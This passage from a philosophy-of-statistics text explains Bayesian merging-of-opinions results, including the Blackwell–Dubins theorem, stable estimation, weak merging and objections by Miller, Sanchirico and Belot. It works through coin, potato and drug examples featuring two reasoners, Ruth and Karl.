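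This extends the convergence argument from a short list of hypotheses to every possible frequency. As the person sees more tosses, she updates M by Bayes' rule and can expect its weight to gather around a single value. The one exception is when M puts all its weight on one value from the start. She then regards the tosses as independent, with a chance she already knows, so nothing she sees will change her prediction.

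### A coin that might have any bias

Suppose Ruth and Karl find another coin. Ruth expects mostly tails, as strongly as if she had already counted one head and nine tails. Karl expects mostly heads, as if he had counted nine heads and one tail. Statisticians call these priors Beta(1,9) and Beta(9,1). The method is the same as counting imaginary conjurors in Carnap's λ-system, except that Ruth and Karl each divide their ten imaginary tosses unequally.

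After n real tosses with k heads, their probabilities that the next toss will land heads are

Ruth: (1 + k) / (10 + n)

Karl: (9 + k) / (10 + n)

Both judge the tosses exchangeable. Ruth, for instance, gives a head followed by a tail a probability of 1/10 × 9/11, and a tail followed by a head the same probability, 9/10 × 1/11. But she doesn't treat the tosses as independent, since a single head raises her probability of a head on the next toss from 0.10 to 0.18.

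Subtracting one formula from the other gives a gap of 8/(10 + n). The number of heads cancels out, so the two predictions converge at the same rate however the tosses fall. The results affect only the value they approach. In the table, 60% of the tosses land heads.

| Tosses | Heads | Ruth: next toss is heads | Karl: next toss is heads | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
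| 100 | 60 | 0.555 | 0.627 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.595 | 0.603 | 0.008 |

Here Ruth and Karl are estimating a frequency, and both estimates approach the frequency they observe. The gap between their estimates shrinks from the first toss, although neither comes close to certainty about the next toss.

They come to agree more slowly about the distant future. After the 1,000 tosses, Karl gives about a 60% chance that the coin's long-run frequency of heads is above 59.9%, while Ruth gives about 40%, even though their forecasts for the next toss differ by less than one percentage point. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, reports a similar simulation, with priors of Beta(1,8) and Beta(8,1) and a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, the two forecasts for the next toss are about one percentage point apart. But the total variation distance, the largest difference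 between the probabilities that the two people give to any single event, is still 0.23, down from 0.99 at the start.

Ruth and Karl need about twice as many tosses to halve the gap between their predictions for the next toss, but about four times as many to halve the total variation distance. The distance shrinks more slowly because each person's uncertainty about the long-run frequency shrinks too, and a small difference between their best guesses still matters when both are confident of those guesses to within a percentage point or two.

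### Stable estimation

A scientist who has finished an experiment may not be able to wait for more data, so she wants to know whether her prior still matters. Edwards, Lindman and Savage's 1963 principle of stable estimation gives conditions under which a person can replace her actual prior with a flat one and get nearly the same posterior. If two people both meet these conditions, they will nearly agree.

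In a lecture he published with colleagues, Savage used the example of weighing a potato to explain the idea, which he then called precise measurement. Someone holding the potato has only a vague idea of its weight. She puts it on a balance whose errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 gram, and it reads 174.3 grams. Savage required her prior to be nearly constant close to the reading, varying by at most a few per cent over any ten grams. He also required that it not be enormously higher anywhere else, say by a factor of a thousand.

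She can check both conditions even if she can't state her prior exactly. The balance has less than one chance in a million of being wrong by more than 5 grams. Even if her prior were a thousand times higher beyond 5 grams of the reading than within it, the values beyond would hold only about 0.06% of her posterior probability. Within 5 grams, her prior is nearly flat, so it hardly affects the shape of her posterior. Whatever she thought before, she should now believe that the weight is about 174.3 grams, with a standard deviation of about 1 gram.

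Priors that fall somewhat short of Savage's standard can still give close agreement. Suppose Ruth's and Karl's priors are normal distributions centred on 150 and 200 grams respectively, each with a standard deviation of 50 grams. Each prior changes by about a tenth over the ten grams around the reading. After a single weighing, their best guesses differ by 0.02 grams.

Now suppose Karl weighed a potato on the same balance yesterday, got 179 grams, and is practically certain that today's potato is the same one. His prior has a narrow peak almost 5 grams from today's reading, so it breaks Savage's second condition. He will average the two readings to get about 176.7 grams, while Ruth, who knows nothing about yesterday's weighing, stays at 174.3. Their estimates now differ by more than two of the balance's standard deviations, although the balance is as accurate as before.

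The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys had used much the same calculation, but he generally held that a person who knows nothing about a quantity should start with an exactly flat prior. Savage replied that nobody holds such an opinion, even about a potato, and that Jeffreys had presented a valuable approximation as an exact conclusion. The difference matters because the approximation holds only under certain conditions, and a scientist who treats the flat prior as the correct starting point for everyone has no reason to check whether her colleagues' priors have narrow peaks.

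### What the two people must already share

Ruth and Karl can start with very different probabilities and still end up with similar ones, but only if they already agree about many other things.

- They need a list of hypotheses that includes the truth, and neither may give the true one a probability of zero. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and they have considered only 50% and 60%, they will both become sure of 60%.

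- They must agree on the likelihoods. Savage thought that people usually do in ordinary statistical work, but he insisted that likelihoods are opinions too. Scientists may say that their measurements follow a normal distribution, and then start to doubt it when one of fifteen readings lies far from the rest. Randomisation can help. Suppose that a coin decides which patient in each of ten matched pairs gets a drug, and that the treated patient does better every time. Anyone who trusts the coin gives this result a probability of 1 in 1,024 if the drug makes no difference, whatever they think of the patients. They may still disagree about how probable it is if the drug works.

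- They must see the same data and both conditionalise on them. They need not agree about why the observations stopped when they did. If an experimenter finds 6 red-eyed flies among 100, Savage held that it makes no difference whether he had planned to examine 100 flies or to continue until he found 6 with red eyes. Both plans give likelihoods in the same proportions, so everyone's odds change by the same factor. Many statisticians rejected this, because their tests depend on the plan.

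- Their priors must be moderate enough for the amount of data they will actually have. A person with one chance in a trillion meets every condition of Savage's theorem and still disagrees with Ruth after 1,000 tosses.

- They must both treat the observations as repetitions of the same thing, although a more general theorem relaxes this requirement. If Karl thinks that the coin is wearing down and Ruth doesn't, a head from the first hour tells her more about the next toss than it tells him.

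## Does agreement follow when the data are not repeated trials?

Suppose Karl's theory is that the coin is wearing down, so that the chance of heads rises slowly from 50% to 70% and then stays there. Ruth thinks the coin is probably staying fair. Savage's proof doesn't cover this case, because it requires repeated trials. Much of the evidence outside games of chance is like this. With inflation figures and election results, for example, each result may depend on earlier ones, and the conditions keep changing.

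David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962) that two people's opinions can come together even when the data are not repeated trials. Their proof instead assumes a condition on what the two people regard as impossible.

### The theorem

Ruth and Karl each assign a probability to every event that concerns the infinite sequence of observations, Ruth using P and Karl using Q. Karl's probabilities are absolutely continuous with respect to Ruth's, written Q ≪ P, if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q.

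After n observations, both conditionalise on what they have seen. The total variation distance between their forecasts of everything still to come is

dₙ = sup |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)|

Here x₁ to xₙ are the observations so far, and "sup" means the largest difference over all events A. At a distance of 0, Ruth and Karl agree about every event. At a distance of 1, there is an event of which one of them is certain and which the other considers impossible. Blackwell and Dubins proved that

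if Q ≪ P, then dₙ → 0 with Q-probability one.

"With Q-probability one" means that Karl is certain of it. If P ≪ Q as well, Ruth is also certain.

In the case of the worn coin, suppose that Ruth gives Karl's theory a probability of 10%, Karl gives it 90%, and both give the rest to the theory that the coin stays fair. Each of them considers an event impossible only if it has probability zero on both theories, so they consider the same events impossible. Both can therefore be certain that their predictions will merge.

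Agreement does not require independent observations or identical trials. The chance of heads may change from toss to toss, and each result may depend on all the earlier ones. The observations may also be of different kinds, such as a coin toss on Monday and a rainfall reading on Tuesday. Ruth and Karl do not need to share a statistical model either.

### Why the theorem is true

The proof, which QuantEcon sets out in full, tracks the ratio Zₙ, which is Karl's probability for the sequence seen so far divided by Ruth's. Each new result x multiplies Zₙ by Q(x)/P(x), where Q(x) and P(x) are Karl's and Ruth's probabilities for x given the earlier results. If the ratio stops changing, the two must be giving nearly the same probabilities to whatever happens next.

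To see why it stops, imagine that Karl starts with one dollar. Before each toss he divides his whole fortune between heads and tails in proportion to his own probabilities, at odds that Ruth considers fair. If he gives heads 60%, she gives it 50% and the coin lands heads, his fortune grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5. After n tosses he has Zₙ dollars. Ruth's expectation of his fortune after the next toss is

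Σ P(x) × Zₙ × Q(x)/P(x) = Zₙ × Σ Q(x) = Zₙ

So Ruth always expects Karl's fortune to stay the same on average. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that never falls below zero settles on a finite value with probability one. If Karl's fortune kept swinging between $1 and $2 forever, someone could back him whenever it fell to $1 and withdraw whenever it reached $2. She would make unlimited gains without ever risking a loss of more than a dollar, which a fair game does not allow.

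Doob's result makes Ruth certain that the ratio will settle. Since Karl considers impossible whatever she does, he is certain of it too. Absolute continuity also makes Karl certain that the final value, Z, is above zero. The distance between their forecasts is then

dₙ = E(|Z − Zₙ|) / 2Zₙ

where E is Ruth's expectation given the first n observations. The top of the fraction is how far she expects the ratio still to move, and it shrinks to zero as the ratio settles. The bottom approaches a number above zero, so the distance goes to zero.

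With the worn coin, Z can take only two values. The ratio ends at 90%/10%, or 9, if the coin is wearing down, and at 1/9 if it stays fair. The table shows what happens as the tosses favour the theory that the coin is wearing down.

| Likelihood ratio for "wearing down" | Ruth: wearing down | Karl: wearing down | Zₙ | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
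| 9 | 50% | 98.8% | 4.56 | 0.49 |
| 81 | 90% | 99.9% | 8.11 | 0.10 |
| 729 | 98.8% | 99.98% | 8.89 | 0.01 |

In the third row, the ratio starts at 8.11. Ruth thinks there is a 90% chance that it will rise by 0.89 to 9, and a 10% chance that it will fall by 8 to 1/9. Her expected movement is 1.6. Dividing that by twice 8.11 gives about 0.10, which is also the gap between their probabilities that the coin is wearing down.

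### Who can be certain of agreement

The condition can hold in one direction but not the other. Suppose that Ruth considers every long-run frequency of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. Karl is certain that the coin favours tails, and considers every frequency below one half equally likely. Karl rules out everything that Ruth rules out, so he is certain that their predictions will merge. Ruth gives this only an even chance, because she thinks the coin is as likely to favour heads as tails, and no evidence could persuade Karl that it favours heads.

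QuantEcon shows that the distance between them is exactly Ruth's probability that the coin favours heads. After ten tosses, it is 0.11 if three landed heads and 0.89 if seven did. QuantEcon also simulated 40 coins whose frequencies were drawn from a prior like Ruth's. After 3,000 tosses, the distance was within 0.004 of either 0 or 1 for every coin. Karl is certain that they will agree, but he is right only if he is also right that the coin favours tails.

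The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes. QuantEcon repeated its simulation with the priors Beta(1,8) and Beta(8,1), but drew each coin's frequency of heads from the first person's prior. The average distance was still 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. Agreement was slowest for coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, because the second person had thought such coins extremely improbable.

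People can even expect an observation to increase their disagreement. In a small QuantEcon example with five possible outcomes, the distance between two people's predictions starts at 0.20. One person expects it to be 0.23 after the first observation, and the other expects 0.30. The second observation reveals the outcome and removes the disagreement.

### Agreeing about the next toss but not the whole future

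Suppose now that a coin is fair, that Karl is certain it is, and that Ruth again considers every frequency of heads equally likely. Karl always gives heads a probability of one half. After k heads in n tosses, Ruth gives it a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches one half as n grows. After 10,000 tosses, she will usually be within one percentage point of him.

However many tosses they have seen, Ruth will give a probability of 0 that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly one half, and the other person will give a probability of 1. Ruth spread her belief evenly over infinitely many frequencies, so each one got a probability of zero, and conditionalising never raises a probability from zero. Neither person's probabilities are absolutely continuous with respect to the other's, and the distance between their forecasts of the whole future stays at 1.

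The next table shows how far apart they are after 10,000 tosses of which exactly half landed heads.

| What they are forecasting | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| The next toss | 0 |
| The next 100 tosses | 0.002 |
| The next 10,000 tosses | 0.17 |
| The next million tosses | 0.80 |
| The next 100 million tosses | 0.97 |
| The whole future | 1 |

Ruth still thinks that the frequency of heads might be 49.5% or 50.5%. Over 100 tosses, this makes hardly any difference to her prediction. Over a million tosses, Karl is almost sure that the number of heads will be within 1,500 of 500,000, while Ruth would not be surprised if it were 5,000 away.

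The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer named this limited kind of agreement weak merging. Two people's opinions merge weakly if, for any fixed number of future observations, the distance between their forecasts of those observations goes to zero as evidence accumulates. Ruth's and Karl's opinions merge weakly. After a million tosses, half of them heads, the distance between their forecasts of the next 10,000 would have fallen from 0.17 to about 0.002. More tosses would change every row of the table except the last.

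Weak merging is enough for most practical purposes, because nobody has to act on a forecast of an endless sequence. But in the table, Ruth and Karl agree closely only over periods much shorter than the record they have seen. People who share ten years of data may agree about next month and still disagree a good deal about the next fifty years.

Ruth could satisfy the theorem's condition by giving some probability to the hypothesis that the coin is exactly fair. Karl would then be certain that their predictions will merge. But if she gives it 1%, she needs about 15,000 tosses to reach even odds on that hypothesis, even if exactly half land heads. If she gives it one chance in a million, she needs about 1.6 trillion. Evidence against a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time builds up very slowly because such a coin behaves so much like a fair one.

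Absolute continuity is necessary for agreement about the whole future. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1994 that if Ruth's forecasts merge with Karl's in Blackwell and Dubins's sense, with Q-probability one, then Q ≪ P. The philosopher Francesca Zaffora Blando therefore treats merging and absolute continuity as equivalent in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*.

When Q stands for the true chances instead of Karl's opinion, the theorem gives a condition under which Ruth's forecasts will approach the truth. If her prior is spread evenly over all frequencies, she doesn't meet this condition, whatever the coin's true frequency is. Her forecast of the next toss becomes accurate, but QuantEcon notes that her forecast of the whole future stays at a distance of 1 from the truth. So two people with smooth priors over all frequencies can merge with each other without either merging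 fully with the truth.

### Theories, communities and uncertain evidence

Blackwell and Dubins considered events in a sequence of observations, but scientists also want to agree about theories. In *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982), Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a similar result for sentences in a language that can express both arithmetic and facts about observations. One such sentence is "the coin will land heads infinitely often", which no finite number of tosses could prove or refute.

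Gaifman and Snir assumed that the evidence would eventually distinguish any two possible worlds. A person can then be certain that her probability for each sentence will approach 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Two people who give probability zero to the same sentences can be certain that their opinions will merge. Without the assumption about evidence, the result fails. For example, people may disagree for ever about the two-headed coin and the hidden magnet.

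Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld extended the theorem in 1990 from pairs of people to whole communities. If every pair in a finite community will eventually merge in their forecasts, the whole community will have merged once the slowest pair has. This remains true if the community includes people whose priors are weighted averages of its members' priors, because their later forecasts will be weighted averages of the members' forecasts and so can't lie outside the members' range.

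In an infinite community, any two members can merge without there ever being a time when everyone nearly agrees. For example, the members might initially give "the coin is weighted" one chance in ten, one in a hundred, one in a thousand and so on without end. After any number of tosses, some member began with so low a probability that she still thinks the coin is fair. Schervish and Seidenfeld avoided such cases by requiring the set of opinions to be compact, which means, roughly, that it includes any opinion its members' opinions approach. In this example, the set would have to include the opinion of someone who gives "weighted" a probability of zero, and the others can't merge with her if the coin is weighted.

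All these results assume that people are certain of what they observed. If Ruth glimpses a toss in poor light, she may become only 80% sure that it landed heads. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. She should average the probabilities she would have if sure of heads with those she would have if sure of tails, giving them weights of 80% and 20%.

Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, proved that opinions also merge under one form of Jeffrey's rule, when the evidence is uncertain but "solid". Opinions do not always merge when the evidence is "fluid", and he concluded that lasting rational disagreement can be expected in many situations.

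Uncertain evidence could leave people in disagreement. Suppose that Ruth and Karl start at 50% and 1% for "two-headed", as before, but the light is failing, so they learn less from each glimpse than from the one before. Suppose also that all the glimpses together could never multiply anyone's odds by more than 4. Ruth's probability would then never rise above 80%, or Karl's above 4%, however long they watched.

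### Agreeing about what counts as random

Zaffora Blando interprets absolute continuity as a kind of shared belief, for learners whose priors a computer could calculate. A prior makes its holder certain that the data will show some regularities. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair, for example, is also certain that half the tosses will land heads in the long run. A sequence is algorithmically random relative to her prior if it shows all the regularities of this kind that a computable rule can specify. As a whole, such a sequence is typical of what she expects, although she can't predict the individual results.

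Algorithmic randomness has several definitions, which differ in the regularities they include. Zaffora Blando shows that on nearly all the standard ones, if every sequence that is random relative to Karl's prior is also random relative to Ruth's, then Q ≪ P. Karl can then be certain that their predictions will merge. She interprets this condition as a shared belief about how uniform nature is. Two people who disagree about how probable various sequences are will still come to agree if they expect the same large-scale order in the data.

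The exception is the definition called weak 1-randomness. It includes only regularities that a finite number of observations could confirm, such as "tails will come up at least once", so it leaves out the law that the frequency of heads settles down. Two learners can agree about which sequences are random in this sense and still fail to merge, although Zaffora Blando leaves open whether they must merge weakly. Learners therefore have to agree beforehand about some patterns that no finite amount of data could confirm to be sure of merging fully.

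### How much the condition assumes

The economists Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, argued that absolute continuity is a much stronger condition than it looks, and that a person need not be dogmatic to violate it. They reached this view by proving the theorem a second way, using bets.

Suppose that Karl is certain that a coin is fair, and Ruth is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. They agree that Karl will pay Ruth $9 for every head and Ruth will pay Karl $11 for every tail. Karl expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9, or $1 a toss. Ruth expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11, which is also $1 a toss. By the law of large numbers, each is certain of winning an average of $1 a toss in the long run. Each is therefore certain of something that the other considers impossible, so absolute continuity fails.

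Miller and Sanchirico showed how to construct such bets from any lasting disagreement. If two people's probabilities for future events differ by more than a fixed amount infinitely often, they can keep betting on those events, settling each bet before making the next. The stakes have an upper limit because the disagreement behind each bet exceeds the fixed amount, and a version of the law of large numbers again makes both people certain of winning. So if Q ≪ P, Karl must consider endless disagreement of this kind impossible.

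The proof also shows that assuming absolute continuity comes close to assuming convergence, because it rules out any disagreement between the two people that could support such a series of bets. Miller and Sanchirico could not find an independent description of how people with absolutely continuous opinions would behave, and concluded that in practice the condition amounts to convergence.

They also warned against intuitions that come from finite cases. Someone who gives every sequence of ten tosses the same probability rules nothing out, so she seems open-minded. But if she extends this attitude to an endless series, she becomes completely certain that the coin is fair. She is then as dogmatic as Karl and gives heads a probability of one half whatever she sees.

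Kalai and Lehrer had defended absolute continuity with a "grain of truth" argument. The condition holds if Ruth gives even a tiny probability to the process that produces the data, and refusing to do so seems dogmatic. Miller and Sanchirico replied that there are too many possible processes for her to give each one a positive probability. At most ten can have a probability of a tenth or more, at most a hundred can have a hundredth or more, and so on, so the processes she gives a positive probability must fit on a numbered list. No numbered list, even an endless one, can include every possible process. Ruth would have to know a great deal before the first observation to be confident that her list includes the true one.

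Sometimes the condition depends on details of opinion that nobody could report. Suppose that Ruth and Karl take readings from an instrument whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. Ruth is certain that the errors average zero, while Karl is certain that the instrument reads too high by 2/m on the m-th reading. QuantEcon calculates that after 100 readings the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is 0.08. If Karl instead puts the excess at 2/√m, that distance stays at 1 for ever, even though after 100 readings their forecasts of the next one are only 0.08 apart. By a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani's, the result depends on whether the squares of the excesses add up to a finite total, as they do for 2/m but not for 2/√m.

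In *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997), Miller and Sanchirico imagined drawing two people's priors at random from all possible priors over endless sequences of zeros and ones. Under a very permissive definition of "at random", the probability that the two have any chance of merging even weakly is zero. Almost surely, each person is certain of something that the other considers impossible.

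Real people don't get their priors from such a lottery, so this result doesn't show that two experts are unlikely to agree. Experts often share a great deal before they see the data. If Ruth and Karl both judge a series of tosses exchangeable and spread their beliefs smoothly over all frequencies, they give probability zero to the same events, and both can be certain that they will merge. Miller and Sanchirico accept that absolute continuity is reasonable when people already agree that the trials are independent and identical and that only finitely many quantities are unknown. Their argument does show that such agreement comes from what people already share, since conditionalisation alone gives no reason to expect it. They wanted researchers to state these shared assumptions and base them on evidence about how people form beliefs.

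### Probabilities that are only finitely additive

The theorem also relies on countable additivity, the rule that when infinitely many mutually exclusive events form a numbered list, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Savage's postulates don't require this rule. Under them, Ruth can be certain that a coin will one day start landing only heads, yet give probability zero to its starting at any particular toss. Countable additivity rules this out, because the probabilities for the individual tosses would have to add up to one, and a sum of zeros is zero.

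Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, use an opinion of this kind to show that the theorem can fail. In a simple version of their example, Karl is certain that the coin will always be fair. Ruth gives Karl's theory a probability of one half. She gives the other half to the possibility that the coin is fair up to some toss and lands heads on every toss after that, but she gives probability zero to the change happening at any particular toss. The condition of the theorem holds because Ruth gives Karl's theory positive probability, so any event that has probability zero for her also has probability zero for him.

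After a thousand tosses, Ruth has learned nothing about whether the change will come, because she was already certain that it would not come within the first thousand tosses, or within any other finite number. She and Karl therefore give identical forecasts for any finite stretch of tosses. But however many tosses they see, Karl remains certain that tails will keep turning up for ever, while Ruth still gives this a probability of one half.

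Pomatto and colleagues also identified the opinions for which this cannot happen. An opinion merges with every opinion that is absolutely continuous with respect to it unless it is a mixture of two different opinions that give the same probability to every finite sequence. Ruth's opinion is such a mixture, so no finite amount of data can favour one part of it over the other.

The same distinction affects whether a tester can expose a forecaster who only pretends to know something. If the tester has to allow every opinion that satisfies Savage's postulates, a pretender can choose forecasts that will very probably pass any test honest experts would expect to pass. If she allows only immune opinions, she can design a test that honest experts expect to pass and that a pretender can fail.

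Ruth's opinion about the coin is strange, but it does not affect any forecast she and Karl could check. Most probability theory assumes countable additivity, which excludes her opinion. But a personalist who excludes it to secure agreement is adding a requirement to Savage's postulates.

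## Do the convergence theorems answer Hesse?

Suppose Ruth and Karl are doctors testing a new drug on adults. Both begin by treating every recovery rate as equally likely. Ruth thinks there is a 90% probability that children recover at the same rate as adults, while Karl puts it at 10%. Both think that if the rates differ, knowing the adult rate would not help them predict the children's rate, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

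| Patients treated so far | Ruth: first or next child recovers | Karl: first or next child recovers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 adults, of whom 8 recover | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 100 adults, of whom 80 recover | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 adults, of whom 8,000 recover | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| The same 10,000 adults and 10 children, of whom 8 recover | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The doctors agree about adults throughout. After 10,000 adults have been treated, Ruth's forecast for the first child is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.77, and Karl's is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.53. Treating more adults will not bring these forecasts closer, because the results in adults are equally probable whether or not children respond in the same way. Results from ten children then bring the forecasts to within four percentage points of each other.

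Both doctors meet the condition of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, so their forecasts will merge if they go on treating children. But the theorem doesn't help them with the first child, who differs from every patient they have seen. Hesse described this situation in her argument about the next instance, which gives reasons to doubt that convergence removes the need for prior judgements. She returned to Bayesian methods in "Bayesian Methods and the Initial Probabilities of Theories" (in *Induction, Probability, and Confirmation*, edited by Maxwell and Anderson, 1975). Other philosophers have found further difficulties in the theorems themselves.

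### Evidence of different kinds

Savage's proof assumes repeated trials with fixed probabilities, and little scientific evidence is like that. The evidence for Newton's theory of gravitation included falling bodies, the orbits of planets and the tides, which are not repeated trials of the same experiment. If opinions converged only through such repetition, convergence could not explain much of the agreement in science.

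Blackwell and Dubins dropped this assumption, and so did James Hawthorne, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on inductive logic. His convergence theorem for likelihood ratios covers a series of different experiments. If the results are independent given each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios still multiply. Convergence then depends on the average of I, the expected amount that an observation adds to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Some experiments may contribute almost nothing, provided that the average doesn't shrink towards zero.

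Under these conditions a false hypothesis will very probably end up with a probability near 0. Hawthorne is more cautious about the true hypothesis, writing that its probability "may" approach 1. That happens only if the evidence eliminates all its rivals together, and evidence that counts heavily against one rival may not count against another.

So the lack of repeated trials is not a good objection to convergence in general. But a trial in adults has an I of zero for whether children respond as adults do. Hawthorne's theorem lets Ruth and Karl combine different kinds of evidence once they have judged how probable each result would be under each hypothesis. To judge this for a child, they must first decide what the hypotheses imply about children. If Ruth's hypothesis were simply "the drug works in 80% of patients", she would have assumed that it works equally often in adults and children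 before she calculated anything.

### Predictions that cannot wait

A guarantee of agreement after endless evidence is little use to a doctor who has to treat a child today. Savage and his colleagues addressed some cases with limited evidence through stable estimation, in which an accurate measurement outweighs any two priors that are nearly flat around it. Ruth and Karl are in that position with adults, but neither has measured anything in a child.

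Hawthorne's answer was to put bounds on the speed of convergence. The easier case is a series of experiments that could refute a hypothesis outright. If each has at least a probability δ of giving a result that the false hypothesis rules out, the probability that at least one of m experiments refutes it is at least

1 − (1 − δ)ᵐ

With δ = 0.1, 44 experiments are enough to make this 99%.

Most evidence refutes nothing, so Hawthorne also bounded the probability of reaching a given likelihood ratio. The reasoning uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability that a quantity falls far from its average. If the observations are independent given the true hypothesis, the probability that the likelihood ratio in its favour exceeds L after n observations is at least

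1 − V / [n × (I − (ln L)/n)²]

V is the average variance of the logarithm of an observation's likelihood ratio, and the formula applies once nI is greater than ln L. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, compared with a fair one, I is 0.020 and V is 0.039. The formula guarantees a 95% chance of a ratio above 100 after about 2,400 tosses. About 640 are enough, but the formula gives a higher number because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which doesn't use the shape of the distribution.

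These numbers are finite, so convergence theorems do not concern only an infinite future. But the numbers depend heavily on which hypotheses people are comparing. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time instead of 60%, it takes about 65,000 tosses to have the same chance of a ratio above 100. In a new field, where researchers have made few observations and the rival theories make similar predictions, the bounds may show only that agreement will take many more observations.

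For some predictions the formula doesn't apply. Suppose Ruth gives one chance in a million to the hypothesis that emeralds first examined in 2050 or later will be blue, while Karl gives it an even chance. Every emerald they examine before then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so they will disagree as much as ever at the end of 2049, though the first emerald examined in 2050 may settle the matter. Karl is coherent, even if few people would take his opinion seriously, and he and Ruth both meet the conditions for eventual agreement.

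Each time Karl is wrong, he could postpone the predicted change by a year, to 2051, then 2052, and so on. Even so, if he always gave some probability to "emeralds will never change", he would eventually become nearly sure of it. Countable additivity makes his probabilities for all the possible years add up to at most one, so the total for the years still to come must shrink towards zero. He and Ruth would come to agree partly because they kept seeing green emeralds, and partly because this rule prevents him from reserving a fixed share of his belief for a change that is still to come.

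### Unlisted possibilities

The theorems also apply only to people who already agree about what is possible. In *Bayesianism, Convergence and Social Epistemology*, Shaffer (2008) argued that members of real scientific communities often disagree significantly about this. He concluded that Bayesians must either accept that nobody has objectively confirmed actual theories, or say that evidence confirms a theory only relative to a community whose members share the right beliefs about what is possible. He thought such communities were too unrepresentative to matter.

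His conclusion is probably too strong. People with incompatible opinions about the whole future can still merge weakly, and so come to agree about the next hundred tosses of a coin. Ruling out a false theory may also do no harm. The difference matters when one person has ruled out the truth, or something that affects a prediction people need.

Scientists cannot give every serious theory some probability, as a personalist may advise, because nobody can list the theories in advance. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory could explain. Astronomers proposed an undiscovered planet near the Sun, or a ring of dust. None of them could have given a probability to general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

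Scientists could reserve some probability for "a theory nobody has thought of", but that description is too vague to give the observations a likelihood. When someone thinks of the theory, people must decide how much probability to move to it, and conditionalisation doesn't determine the amount. In "Bayes and Beyond" (1997), Geoffrey Hellman took such changes of opinion to show that the Bayesian account of science is incomplete, though not incorrect. The convergence theorems apply after this step, once the set of possibilities is fixed.

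### When no observation would decide

Two theories may also predict all the same observations. In Newton's physics, every experiment gives the same result whether the solar system is at rest in absolute space or moving through it at a constant velocity. If Ruth is nearly certain that it is at rest and Karl is nearly certain that it is moving, no experiment will bring them closer to agreement.

Gaifman and Snir's theorem excludes such pairs by assuming that the evidence eventually distinguishes any two possible worlds. John Earman examined this assumption in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), a sympathetic but critical book about Bayesian accounts of science. Hellman later compared the assumption with the thesis that observations leave the choice between theories open. He found that the assumption seriously limits where the theorems apply, because philosophers who believe this thesis deny what Gaifman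 and Snir assume. The proof therefore gives those philosophers no reason to change their minds.

The difficulty matters less for predictions. Hesse's doctor wants to know whether a drug will work in the next patient, so the doctor can ignore a difference that could never show up in any patient.

She can't ignore differences that would show up only in observations nobody makes. Such differences arise in ordinary medicine as well as in exotic theories of space. Suppose that regulators forbid testing the drug on children. The two theories about children then fit all the evidence anyone will collect, although testing the drug on a single ward of sick children could help to decide between them. For as long as the ban lasts, Ruth and Karl will disagree about something that matters.

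### Certainty of reaching the truth

A further complaint is that the theorems have a "narcissistic character", as Earman put it, because the probability that a person will reach the truth is her own probability. For example, Karl's certainty that Ruth would come to agree with him about a coin favouring tails was no help if the coin favoured heads.

Gordon Belot developed this complaint in "Bayesian Orgulity" (2013). He argued that Bayesian convergence theorems require a kind of arrogance, because even someone whose prior seems open-minded must be certain that she will reach the truth, although there may be a great many sequences of data that would never lead her to it.

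An example shows how Ruth could fail. She wonders whether a coin will eventually land only heads. She gives a probability of ½ to the coin being fair forever. She divides the other ½ among the possibilities that it is fair for the first n tosses and lands only heads after that, giving ¼ to n = 0, ⅛ to n = 1, 1/16 to n = 2 and so on. Suppose the coin lands tails on tosses 1, 7, 19, 43, 91 and so on, where each number is twice the previous one plus 5, and heads on all the others.

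By toss 6, after five heads in a row, Ruth is 91% sure that only heads will follow. The tail on toss 7 shows that no endless run of heads has begun yet, and her probability that one ever will falls below 1%. Eleven heads in a row bring her back to 91%, and then another tail comes. The tails never stop, so no endless run ever begins, but she will become 91% sure infinitely often that one has. Before the first toss, she gave probability zero to all the sequences that would make her beliefs follow this pattern.

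Belot showed that for suitably open-minded priors such failures are typical in a topological sense. This sense can be defined by a game in which two players take turns extending an endless sequence, each adding as many tosses as they like. A property is typical if the second player can always ensure that the finished sequence has it. The second player can always make Ruth fail by adding heads on each turn until she is confident and then adding a tail.

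We shouldn't rely too much on this sense of "typical". The second player could also keep the frequency of heads swinging between 10% and 90% for ever, so sequences with no long-run frequency are typical too. Hardly anyone expects a coin to behave like that. But Belot's point about certainty doesn't depend on how many sequences would prevent Ruth from reaching the truth. It may be reasonable for her to think that she will reach it, but it is harder to see why a slight doubt would make her irrational.

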